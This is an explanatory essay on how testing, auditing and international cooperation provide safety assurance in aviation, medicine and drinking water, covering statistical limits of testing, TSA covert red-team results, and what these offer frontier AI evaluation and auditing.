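# Testing, Auditing and International Cooperation in Aviation, Medicine and Water, and What They Offer AI Safety

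## What are testing, auditing and international cooperation for?

Companies and governments use testing, auditing and international cooperation to show that a product or service is safe enough. Testing means trying out the product or service under known conditions. Auditing means systematically checking an organisation's claims, records and practices against a stated standard. International cooperation here means arrangements by which one country uses another's tests and audits. Aviation, medicine and drinking water depend on different mixes of the three, and some researchers want to use them for advanced AI.

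Airliners depend on testing, auditing and international cooperation. Suppose an American company designs an airliner, a Kenyan airline flies it and it lands in Bangkok. The maker runs ground and flight tests, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether the results meet its rules. Auditors and inspectors go through the factory's records and, later, the airline's maintenance files and crew training. Thai inspectors may look over the parked aircraft, but international cooperation allows Thailand to let it land without having watched the tests or read the files.

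It does so because of a treaty that governments signed in Chicago in 1944. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2000 edition) requires every aircraft on an international flight to have a certificate of airworthiness. The country that registers the aircraft, here Kenya, must issue that certificate or validate one from elsewhere. Other member countries must accept it if the requirements behind it equal or exceed the minimum standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts under the convention.

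### What safety assurance means

Safety assurance means producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can show that an aircraft will never crash. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and over its whole life. The confidence is limited to that scope because an aircraft that is safe with trained crews and regular maintenance may be quite unsafe without them.

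US aviation law gives "safety assurance" a narrower meaning. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the online text of the federal rules, defines it as the processes within a company's internal management system that check whether its risk controls work and whether it meets its own safety objectives. FAA's *Safety Management System* adds that these processes help to identify new hazards. In the broader sense, assurance also has to persuade people outside the company.

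A developer can persuade others with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which draws its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer writes the case and has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, so test reports or a checklist of good practice are not enough on their own. Critics say that an adequate safety case is very hard to write and just as hard to review, and that a poor one creates false confidence.

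Testing, auditing and international cooperation each address a different doubt. Suppose a manufacturer reports that an engine kept running after it sucked in a bird. A test addresses doubt about whether the engine can do this at all. Someone may still suspect that the manufacturer used a specially prepared engine or left two failed runs out of the report. More tests by the same manufacturer will not settle that suspicion, but an auditor with access to the records might. A Thai official still needs a reason to rely on the test and the audit, however good they are, because they took place abroad under another government's supervision. International cooperation is meant to provide that reason.

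The practices also depend on one another. An audit of test records reveals little about a hazard that nobody thought to test for. Countries that cooperate mostly share existing evidence about a product rather than gather more, so a mistaken certificate spreads its error to every country that accepts it.

### Tests that check and tests that attack

In an ordinary verification test, the tester knows beforehand what counts as a pass. Engineers load a wing to the force that the rules prescribe and see whether it holds. A laboratory measures the lead in a water sample and compares it with the legal limit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. It calls the criterion the object must meet a "specified requirement", meaning a need or expectation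 that someone has stated.

A red team is a group authorised to attack or deceive a system in order to find its weaknesses before a real adversary or an accident exposes them. NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the practice in computer security, where the team imitates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation to show what damage a successful attack would do and which defences work. A plain-clothes inspector who tries to carry a dummy weapon through an airport checkpoint is doing the same thing. The inspector may get through because a guard looked away, even if the checkpoint's scanner has passed every verification test.

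Passing a verification test is evidence of how a system behaves under the conditions tested, and how far that evidence applies to other conditions is partly a statistical question. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that those particular attackers did not get in with the time and access they had.

A safety claim also needs more support than a test result, because a test result describes what has already happened and safety claims nearly always concern the future. ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. If a wing holds in a test, someone still has to argue that the wings of the next thousand aircraft will hold.

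### Who does the checking

Makers, customers, outsiders and governments can all run tests and audits, and they have different reasons to want a particular result. The maker knows the product best and has the most to lose from a bad result. An airline that buys an aircraft wants it to be safe, but it also wants it delivered on time. A third party is a checker other than the maker, the operator or their customer.

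ISO/IEC defines a first-party check as one done by the provider itself. This includes an audit by an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control, so working for a different company is not enough to make a checker a third party. The definitions also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm may be independent of its client but still not be impartial, because it hopes to keep the contract.

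Regulators don't fit neatly into this scheme. ISO/IEC list regulators that apply consumer-protection law among the organisations that represent users, which puts them on the customer's side. An aviation regulator, for example, does act for passengers, who cannot inspect an engine themselves. But regulators also have legal powers that ordinary customers lack, such as grounding a fleet or taking a medicine off the market, so it makes sense to treat the state as a separate kind of checker.

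When a maker checks its own product and states that it meets a standard, ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration. They reserve "certification" for statements by third parties. Aviation uses the word more loosely because the state issues the certificates. The wider meaning is more useful for comparing sectors, so certification here means a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard. It is not a legal guarantee. The issuing body can repeat its checks, and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the standard.

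### The chain of checkers

Checking starts inside the company. US rules in the eCFR require airlines and aircraft makers to audit their own operations, investigate incidents and run a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. A company that holds approval both to design and to build the same product must send the FAA a summary of the employee reports every six months. Some of these requirements are recent, and companies that already held both approvals in May 2024 have until 28 May 2027 to comply fully. Internal auditors can see more than outsiders, but they report to managers whom a bad finding may embarrass, so an outside auditor checks the company next.

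An outside auditor may be incompetent or too friendly with the client, and someone who reads only the final report can seldom tell. This is why auditors, laboratories and institutions are accredited, meaning formally recognized as competent to do their work. An accreditor examines the organizations that do the checking, and those organizations inspect the aircraft or test the water. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the accreditor must also establish that they are impartial and work consistently.

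According to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2026), accreditors evaluate one another against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, with support from regional groups of accreditors. SAC, Singapore's accreditation council, reports that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over the work of IAF and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026. Under the principle that UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditor, calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere", a test or certificate from an accredited body can count abroad without a repeat assessment.

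The regulator adds legal force to the checks. It can send its own inspectors, use the work of accredited bodies, or delegate some of its checking to a private body or the regulated company's own staff. Delegation gives the regulator expertise that it may not be able to hire, but it can also leave the company partly checking itself. Regulators need to be checked for this reason, and also because they may lack staff or their government may want to protect a national manufacturer.

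The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries oversee their own aviation industries. By January 2025, it had carried out activities under its audit programme in 187 member states. Its main measure is effective implementation (EI), the percentage of applicable audit questions that a country's oversight system answers satisfactorily.

Few sectors have every link in this order. For an airliner, the chain runs mostly from company to regulator to ICAO, while accreditors matter more for laboratories and private certifiers. The chain also doesn't end in a disinterested judge. ICAO audits the same member states that elect its governing council, and accreditors evaluate their peers. Peers have a motive to be strict, because one careless member lowers the value of everyone's mark, but also a motive to be lenient, because they will be evaluated too. It is not obvious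 in advance which motive will be stronger.

The main institutions in the three sectors do different parts of this work:

| Sector | Institution | Main practice | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Cooperation, audit | Adopts minimum standards for international flight and audits countries' oversight |
| Aviation | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Testing, audit | Certifies aircraft designs, makers and airlines in the United States |
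| Aviation | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Testing, audit | Certifies aircraft designs for the EU and inspects national authorities |
| Aviation | International Air Transport Association (IATA) | Audit | Represents airlines and runs a safety audit programme for them |
| Medicine | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Testing, audit | Reviews evidence on medicines and devices and inspects factories |
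| Medicine | European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Testing, cooperation | Assesses medicines for the EU and coordinates inspections by national authorities |
| Medicine and water | World Health Organization (WHO) | Cooperation | Assesses medicines for international buyers and publishes drinking-water guidelines |
| Water | US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Testing | Sets limits on contaminants in public water and the tests that suppliers must run |
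| Water | Drinking Water Inspectorate (England) | Audit | Reviews water companies' test results and inspects their works |

### Products that travel and services that stay put

An aircraft may come under three governments' authority in a single day, so countries had to agree early on whose certificates count. The Chicago Convention leaves them some discretion. Each country promises to collaborate towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its rules, which commits it more to effort than to identical law. For flights over its own territory, a country may also refuse to recognise a pilot's licence that one of its own citizens got from another country.

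When an aircraft is sold abroad, the buyer's government may want to examine the design for itself. According to FAA (1982), the United States signed bilateral airworthiness agreements because manufacturers could otherwise face repeated certification tests and analysis for each importing country. The agreements made it easier for each side to accept the other's test results and certificates, but aircraft still had to meet the importing country's safety standards. The FAA insisted that these were technical agreements and not trade agreements, although sparing exporters repeated tests and analysis also helps trade.

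Governments can share the work of testing and auditing in two ways. Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept each other's certificates or inspections. Under reliance, a regulator uses another regulator's work but keeps the final decision. For example, a medicines agency may read a foreign inspection report and then make its own decision about the factory. Reliance suits a regulator that lacks the staff to inspect every factory abroad but does not want to hand the decision to a foreign government.

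Medicines often cross borders more than once, since one country may make the active ingredient and another the finished tablets. Unlike an airliner due to land that day, a shipment can wait in a warehouse while officials check its papers. The importing country therefore has more time to make its own checks, if it has the inspectors and laboratories.

Most piped water never crosses a national border, though Singapore does buy some from Malaysia. A household in Leeds drinks what a local company supplies, and no foreign regulator has to decide whether to let it in. Water regulators therefore have little need for mutual recognition. They can usefully share knowledge, such as how much arsenic is harmful, and standards for traded goods such as pipes and treatment chemicals.

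The three fields also test different things. An aircraft maker tests a design and then has to show that each aircraft it builds matches it, and a drug maker does much the same with its batches. A waterworks has no fixed design to approve once and copy, because its source changes with the weather and its pipes age. A clean sample yesterday is weak evidence that the water will be clean tomorrow, so the waterworks has to keep sampling for as long as it supplies water.

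### Frontier AI and evaluations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The usual test is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run many of these themselves, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits in which third parties would get secure access to non-public information and examine the company as a whole as well as its models. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", with government-approved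 standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

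## How much safety can testing prove?

A product can pass every test and still be dangerous. How much a record without failures proves depends mainly on the number of trials. Ten flights without a crash make it very unlikely that an aircraft crashes on half its flights, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it crashes once in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The product survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

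After n independent trials with no failures, a tester can estimate an upper bound on the failure rate p. Testers usually reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95% upper bound the rule of three.

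If 3,000 patients receive a new drug in a trial and none develops liver failure, the upper bound on the rate of liver failure is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trial cannot show that. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

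The rule also assumes that doctors can tell when the drug has caused the side effect. Among 3,000 older patients, some will have heart attacks whether they take the drug or not. Researchers then have to compare the rate of heart attacks with the rate in patients who did not take the drug, and they generally need many more people to detect a small increase.

The same formula gives the chance of missing a problem of known size. Suppose 1% of samples from a water supply would show contamination. Each sample has a 99% chance of missing it, so a company that takes 40 independent samples has a 0.99^40, or about 67%, chance of missing it every time and reporting that the water is clean. The company would need 299 samples to bring that chance below 5%, close to the 300 given by the rule of three.

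Forty water samples from one tap on one morning provide little more evidence than a single sample because they are not independent, and samples from a dry week will miss contamination that heavy rain washes in. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testers can predict how reliable a program will be only if their test cases are statistically representative of the inputs it will meet in use, and that the same program may be much less reliable at one site than at another.

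### One failure in a billion hours

The most frequently quoted target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini trace it to guidance from the FAA, which left software faults out of the figure. A large fleet needs a target this strict. If a system on board just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so each has to be about that good.

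By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show that a design meets the target. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to log those hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years, and no manufacturer would build that many before knowing whether the design was safe enough to sell.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA by a slightly different method. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once. The wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies running at the same time, and 114 years with 10,000. They note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely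 afford more than ten.

Faster testing helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight-control computer, however, handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers have little idle time to remove. Computers have become much cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. But even a billion simulated hours are worth little if the simulator misrepresents conditions such as the weather, or if the check on each answer is unreliable.

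Engineers also can't establish very high reliability by fixing faults as they find them. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper includes test records from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the frequent faults early, and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the failure-free hours before a repair to those after it.

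### How long will a clean record last?

A passenger may care less about an upper bound than about how much longer a system will run without failing, given how long it has already done so. Littlewood and Strigini answer this question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

Call the failure rate λ and the failure-free time so far T. A system with failure rate λ survives for T hours with probability e^(−λT). If the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the revised belief about λ has the density T × e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that belief gives a simple result:

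Probability of surviving t more hours = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of running a billion more hours without failure is about one in a million. The same starting belief gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/T, so the Bayesian answer agrees with the rule of three.

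Few engineers know this little about their own product, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that the starting belief is unrealistic. They therefore worked backwards to find what an observer would have to believe beforehand for 1,000 hours without failure to justify a 50% chance of surviving a million. In one of their solutions, the observer gives the system a 46% chance before the test. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from the earlier belief.

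That would be fine if the observer had good grounds for it. A manufacturer might point to its track record, but the same arithmetic limits what a track record can show. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

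### What fills the gap

Manufacturers certify airliners without waiting 100 years, so they must get their confidence from something besides direct testing. Much of it comes from redundancy, which means fitting extra parts so that the aircraft survives the loss of one. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) explains the arithmetic. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Engineers can confirm the first figure by testing each part, then calculate the second by multiplying.

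Multiplying failure probabilities is accurate only to the extent that the failures are independent. For parts that wear out, engineers can make this assumption reasonable by giving each part its own power supply and housing. Even then, a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely, because birds fly in flocks. An engine can also explode and damage the rest of the aircraft.

Independence is much harder to defend for design mistakes, because two copies of a faulty program fail together. Engineers have tried using versions written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are difficult for any programmer to handle correctly.

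Testing can't easily confirm the assumption of independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. After a century of testing, the engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the whole system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

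Engineers also analyse how failures combine. They ask what would happen if a given part failed, or start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites aviation's requirement that no single fault may lead to a catastrophe. This analysis can find a weakness that would take centuries to appear in a test, but it covers only the combinations that somebody thinks of. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the plane's designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air.

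For software, aviation authorities rely heavily on disciplined development, with reviews, tests and records that become stricter as the possible harm grows. They chose this approach partly because they had no credible way to measure very low failure rates. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which made airliners dependent on flight-critical software, but *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics as admitting that it could not check the software "to a fully verifiable level". Littlewood and Strigini describe the policy as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011, they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce the chance of failure. The problem they identified was missing data, so careful development may well work better than anyone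 has measured.

Another option is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection. This approach suits a reactor, which operators can shut down, better than an aircraft, which has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

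### Does service history do most of the work?

John Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, thinks the official account of aviation safety is misleading. He argues that tests and models cannot justify a one-in-a-billion forecast, yet airliners have mostly been as reliable as forecast. He thinks this is because regulators actually rely on the record of earlier airliners rather than on tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes in a new model will do no harm, and expect it to be about as reliable as the old one.

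This works because airliners fly an enormous number of hours, manufacturers learn from each failure, and designs change slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant. After two de Havilland Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that the metal had cracked at the corners of the rectangular windows. Pressure tests had missed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Manufacturers also put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer adds that each extra nine of reliability, say from 99.99% to 99.999%, requires engineers to allow for events ten times as rare. At some point the events are so rare that engineers can discover them only once the aircraft is in service.

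Downer's main example of what happens without this history is Concorde, a supersonic airliner with a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, before the fleet retired in 2003. A single crash in that many flights is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million. Downer also cites a 1998 estimate that a person taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach even odds of dying in a crash. That is a risk of about one in ten million per flight, so Concorde looks worse even at the lowest rate in its range.

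If Downer is right, aviation has learned how to make one kind of machine extremely reliable, but has no general method that others can borrow. He says anyone with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning. He applies this to nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record.

Bloomfield and Rushby are not answering Downer directly, but their evidence suggests a larger role for disciplined development. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether a system meets its safety requirements. The faults lay in the requirements, as with the 737 MAX. New airliners contain new software with no service history. If verification did little, some of that software would probably have caused a crash by departing from its specification.

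Downer's account also has a gap, because regulators need tests and analysis to satisfy themselves that a change is harmless. He accepts that they can never perfectly define a "light modification". He also mentions research by Slayton and Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. His reply seems a bit too convenient, because it makes it hard to say what kind of change would count against his account.

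Still, Bloomfield and Rushby's only evidence that verification has worked is the many hours airliners have flown. Careful development probably explains why software meets its specification, while service experience reveals what the specification left out. Nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributes to safety, because nearly every modern airliner has had both.

### Why a red team's result is not a failure rate

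The rule of three applies to trials that resemble ordinary use, but a red team deliberately chooses trials that don't. Suppose inspectors try ten ways of carrying a dummy weapon through an airport checkpoint and seven succeed. The share of real smugglers who get through could be higher or lower than 70%, because the inspectors picked methods they expected to work, and real smugglers may know less about the checkpoint or have more time to prepare. If the inspectors repeated one method many times under the same conditions, they could estimate how often it works, but not how often anyone would use it.

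A single successful attempt to get past a safeguard is still enough to act on. For example, an airport that learns how an inspector got through can close the gap without knowing how often that happens.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret. If 300 attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1%, but at best only for further attempts of the same kind by people with the same skill and access. The bound doesn't cover methods the team never thought of. This matters especially for software, which, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. An engineer who loads a bridge well beyond normal traffic can reasonably infer that it will carry lighter loads, but a program that resists a thousand difficult attacks may still fail against an easy one.

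Even an accurate success rate per attempt can be falsely reassuring, because attackers can try again. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker can reuse whatever worked, so later attempts are no longer independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that red-teaming and random testing of AI systems give "very low confidence" that the systems are safe, because testers can see what a system does but have little detailed understanding of how it works. Running more of these tests would not give them that understanding.

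A red team's time and access also affect how much its failure to break in shows. Two weeks of failed attacks by outsiders who see only the public product are much weaker evidence of security than six months of failed attacks by specialists with the design documents. Readers need these details, along with the methods that failed, to judge the result. The organisation can also plant known flaws beforehand and count how many the team finds. If the team misses half of them, its failure to find a real flaw is little evidence that none exists. Finding them all is more encouraging, although the team could still miss the kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

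## What do red teams find in airports, clinics and waterworks?

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at about 440 airports and regularly sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with guns and fake bombs. The inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs separate tests. Both sets of tests have repeatedly revealed serious weaknesses, and TSA has had trouble fixing them.

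### The steps of an exercise

A red-team exercise begins with permission, since testers may carry fake bombs into an airport. Two TSA offices run covert tests, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 26 of them for *Aviation Security* (2019). One office, Inspection, looks for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system, including the machines and written procedures. The other, Security Operations, tests only whether screeners follow the existing procedures, so its tests can't reveal a procedure that would miss a weapon even if everyone followed it.

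The testers then set the scope by writing a scenario that specifies what they will carry and which part of the screening they will try to get past. Inspection bases its scenarios partly on current intelligence and uses only ones that would kill people in a real attack. Security Operations relied mostly on its managers' judgement. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attacks through the faster lanes for low-risk travellers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for 2017 used such a lane. An agency that chooses scenarios this way can run thousands of tests a year and learn little about attacks its own analysts have warned about.

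To protect bystanders, the rules require testers to use fake bombs and to tell the local police and the airport's federal security director, TSA's senior official there, before they start. Otherwise an armed officer might take a tester for a real attacker. But anyone who knows about a test can give it away. Inspection therefore tells the director only just before a test begins, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, since word spreads from one checkpoint to the next. Its testers also prepare a cover story for their trip and stay away from an airport for a set period after testing it.

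After the attempt, the testers meet the screeners and their supervisors to go over what went right and wrong. By law, a screener who fails can't do that task again before completing extra training. Retraining one person is easier than fixing a vague procedure or a scanner that misses some type of threat, because those problems affect many airports and no single airport can fix them.

The last step is a retest, in which the testers try the same attack against the repaired system. According to GAO, Inspection sometimes retests after TSA has formally closed the problem. It would make more sense to close the problem only after a retest shows that the repair works.

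### How often did screeners miss the threat?

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015) reported, citing officials who knew the results, that the inspector general's testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. DHS did not publish it, and the unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), withholds both the number of tests and the results.

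ABC's reporters said the tests covered dozens of airports, but John Roth, the inspector general at the time, told a Senate committee that his auditors had tested eight. Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, gave no failure rate, but he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. The leaked failure count may be slightly off, but any result near it is terrible.

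A sample of 70 attempts is small, but large enough to support that verdict. If the attempts were independent, three catches in 70 put the detection rate for such attempts between about 1% and 12%. Testers need many more attempts to tell whether a repair helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 5% to 10%, by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 435 attempts before the repair and 435 after. Inspection made 280 attempts with one scenario in fiscal year 2016, enough to estimate a detection rate to within about six percentage points.

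TSA has also objected that its testers are unrealistically good. Fishel and colleagues quote John Pistole, then head of TSA, who in 2013 described the agency's red team to Congress as "super terrorists". He said they knew the screening rules exactly and could make and hide things that even the best terrorists could not. If so, real attackers would fail more often, which is one reason a red team's result is not a failure rate. But Roth testified that the 2015 testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". That is a good answer for his own tests, but it doesn't apply to the TSA team Pistole described.

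DHS officials pointed out that the checkpoint is one of several layers of security, which also include sniffer dogs. A tester who gets through has not shown that a real attack would succeed. This is the argument from redundancy again, and it holds only if the other layers exist and work. Roth's auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole and found some of its layers "simply missing".

A scheduled inspection could easily miss this. An inspector who arrives by appointment can confirm that the scanner switches on and the screeners have finished their training, but everyone will be on their best behaviour that day. Spending is also a poor guide to how well screening works. Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2014 and found no improvement since 2009, although TSA had spent more than $550 million on it in that time. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities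 in TSA's Security Operations*, told a House committee that all four of the inspector general's covert tests since 2014 had found weaknesses. He blamed complacent staff, ambiguous procedures and the limits of the technology.

### Easy tests and honest ones

Airport screeners do better when local staff test them. In 2015, an outside contractor repeated tests that TSA's local staff had already run, and the screeners did worse. TSA concluded that its earlier figures had probably been too high, partly because local staff had struggled to keep their tests secret.

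The agency then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The results for checked baggage agreed fairly well. At the checkpoints, screeners caught the headquarters teams less often than the local ones, and the gap was larger than TSA allowed in every six-month period.

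Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of the headquarters ones. GAO's staff saw some of the reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener explained that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams put together their own test bags, so some bags were probably easier to spot than others.

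Meanwhile, TSA was sending the more flattering local figures to the White House budget office every quarter. From fiscal year 2018, it judged airport directors partly on how closely the local and headquarters results agreed. This discourages easy local tests, because a director who allows them will score worse. But directors hear about headquarters tests in advance, so a dishonest one could make the results agree by warning the screeners.

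The testers also had trouble explaining the failures. They had to attribute each one to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the task seriously enough. The headquarters testers GAO asked about this said they had ruled out two of the causes and chosen the third by default. In 2008 GAO had asked TSA to document the causes of failed tests, but ten years later the records still could not reliably show whether a screener needed training or closer supervision.

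TSA decided that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis. It stopped the headquarters comparison in December 2018 and, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* recommendations page, replaced it in March 2020 with Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for certain items over time at a selection of airports. Until then, the agency had run thousands of tests a year without being able to say with confidence whether its screeners were improving.

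### Who repairs the weaknesses?

TSA set up a process in 2015 to make sure somebody dealt with weaknesses affecting the whole agency. Inspection submitted nine of them, three of which involved checkpoints or checked baggage. By September 2018, TSA had resolved none of them through the process. It had closed one after two years, because the office concerned had changed its policy. The other eight had been waiting between four months and two and a half years. Three of those had waited four, five and seven months just for TSA to decide which office was responsible.

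TSA officials told GAO that some repairs needed new technology and the agreement of several offices, and that leadership changes had delayed others. They had also put temporary measures in place for some weaknesses. These explanations were reasonable, but because the process had no deadlines, nobody could tell a difficult repair from a neglected one. GAO later reported that DHS had added time frames, including one for naming the responsible office.

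Bumgardner counted 136 recommendations that the inspector general had made on TSA's security since 2014, of which TSA had carried out 97. Covert tests at 20 airports in 2017 led to eight recommendations, and nearly two years later TSA had completed only one. It had completed none of the six from a test of access to secure areas, but those were only four months old.

A weakness can remain even after an agency carries out the recommendation meant to fix it. The 2015 tests led to one recommendation, which TSA carried out. When the inspector general's team tested checkpoints again in 2017, it still found failures in screener performance, equipment and procedures. Detection may have improved since 2015, but the public can't tell because the results are secret.

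TSA has had at least one clear success with covert testing. In 2016, Security Operations reviewed results from several covert testing programmes and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of objects in carry-on bags. It drew up new procedures to give operators a clearer image, such as having passengers take out electronics larger than a phone. After trials at numerous airports showed that screeners detected more threats, TSA introduced the procedures nationwide.

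### When secrecy stops the repair

Some findings from covert tests have to stay secret, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. But the people who repair a weakness have to know what it is, and in 2025 DHS withheld that information from them.

In July 2025, DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints, ending a rule that dated from 2006. It argued that newer technology and other layers of security made the rule unnecessary. The inspector general's red team then tested the checkpoints. According to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*, sources who knew the results said the tests raised serious concerns about the change.

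DHS made a key finding top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them TSA leaders. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes letters in which the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, asked the department to lift the restriction so that he could discuss the problem with TSA, which had to fix it. He got no answer. Kristi Noem, the secretary at the time, told lawmakers that DHS had carried out all his recommendations, but in March 2026 Cuffari wrote that he had received no evidence of this.

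DHS had 90 days to state whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them. By early April 2026, five months after the final report, it had not done so, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). The Democrat, Senator Tammy Duckworth, wanted TSA to bring back the old shoes-off rule. Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO had been unable to obtain the report for its own review.

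Outsiders can't judge how dangerous the weakness was, and some of this account rests on unnamed sources and on politicians who were pursuing a quarrel. But the dates and the list of 13 people come from the inspector general's letters. The testers' findings couldn't make anyone safer while the agency that runs the checkpoints was unable to read them.

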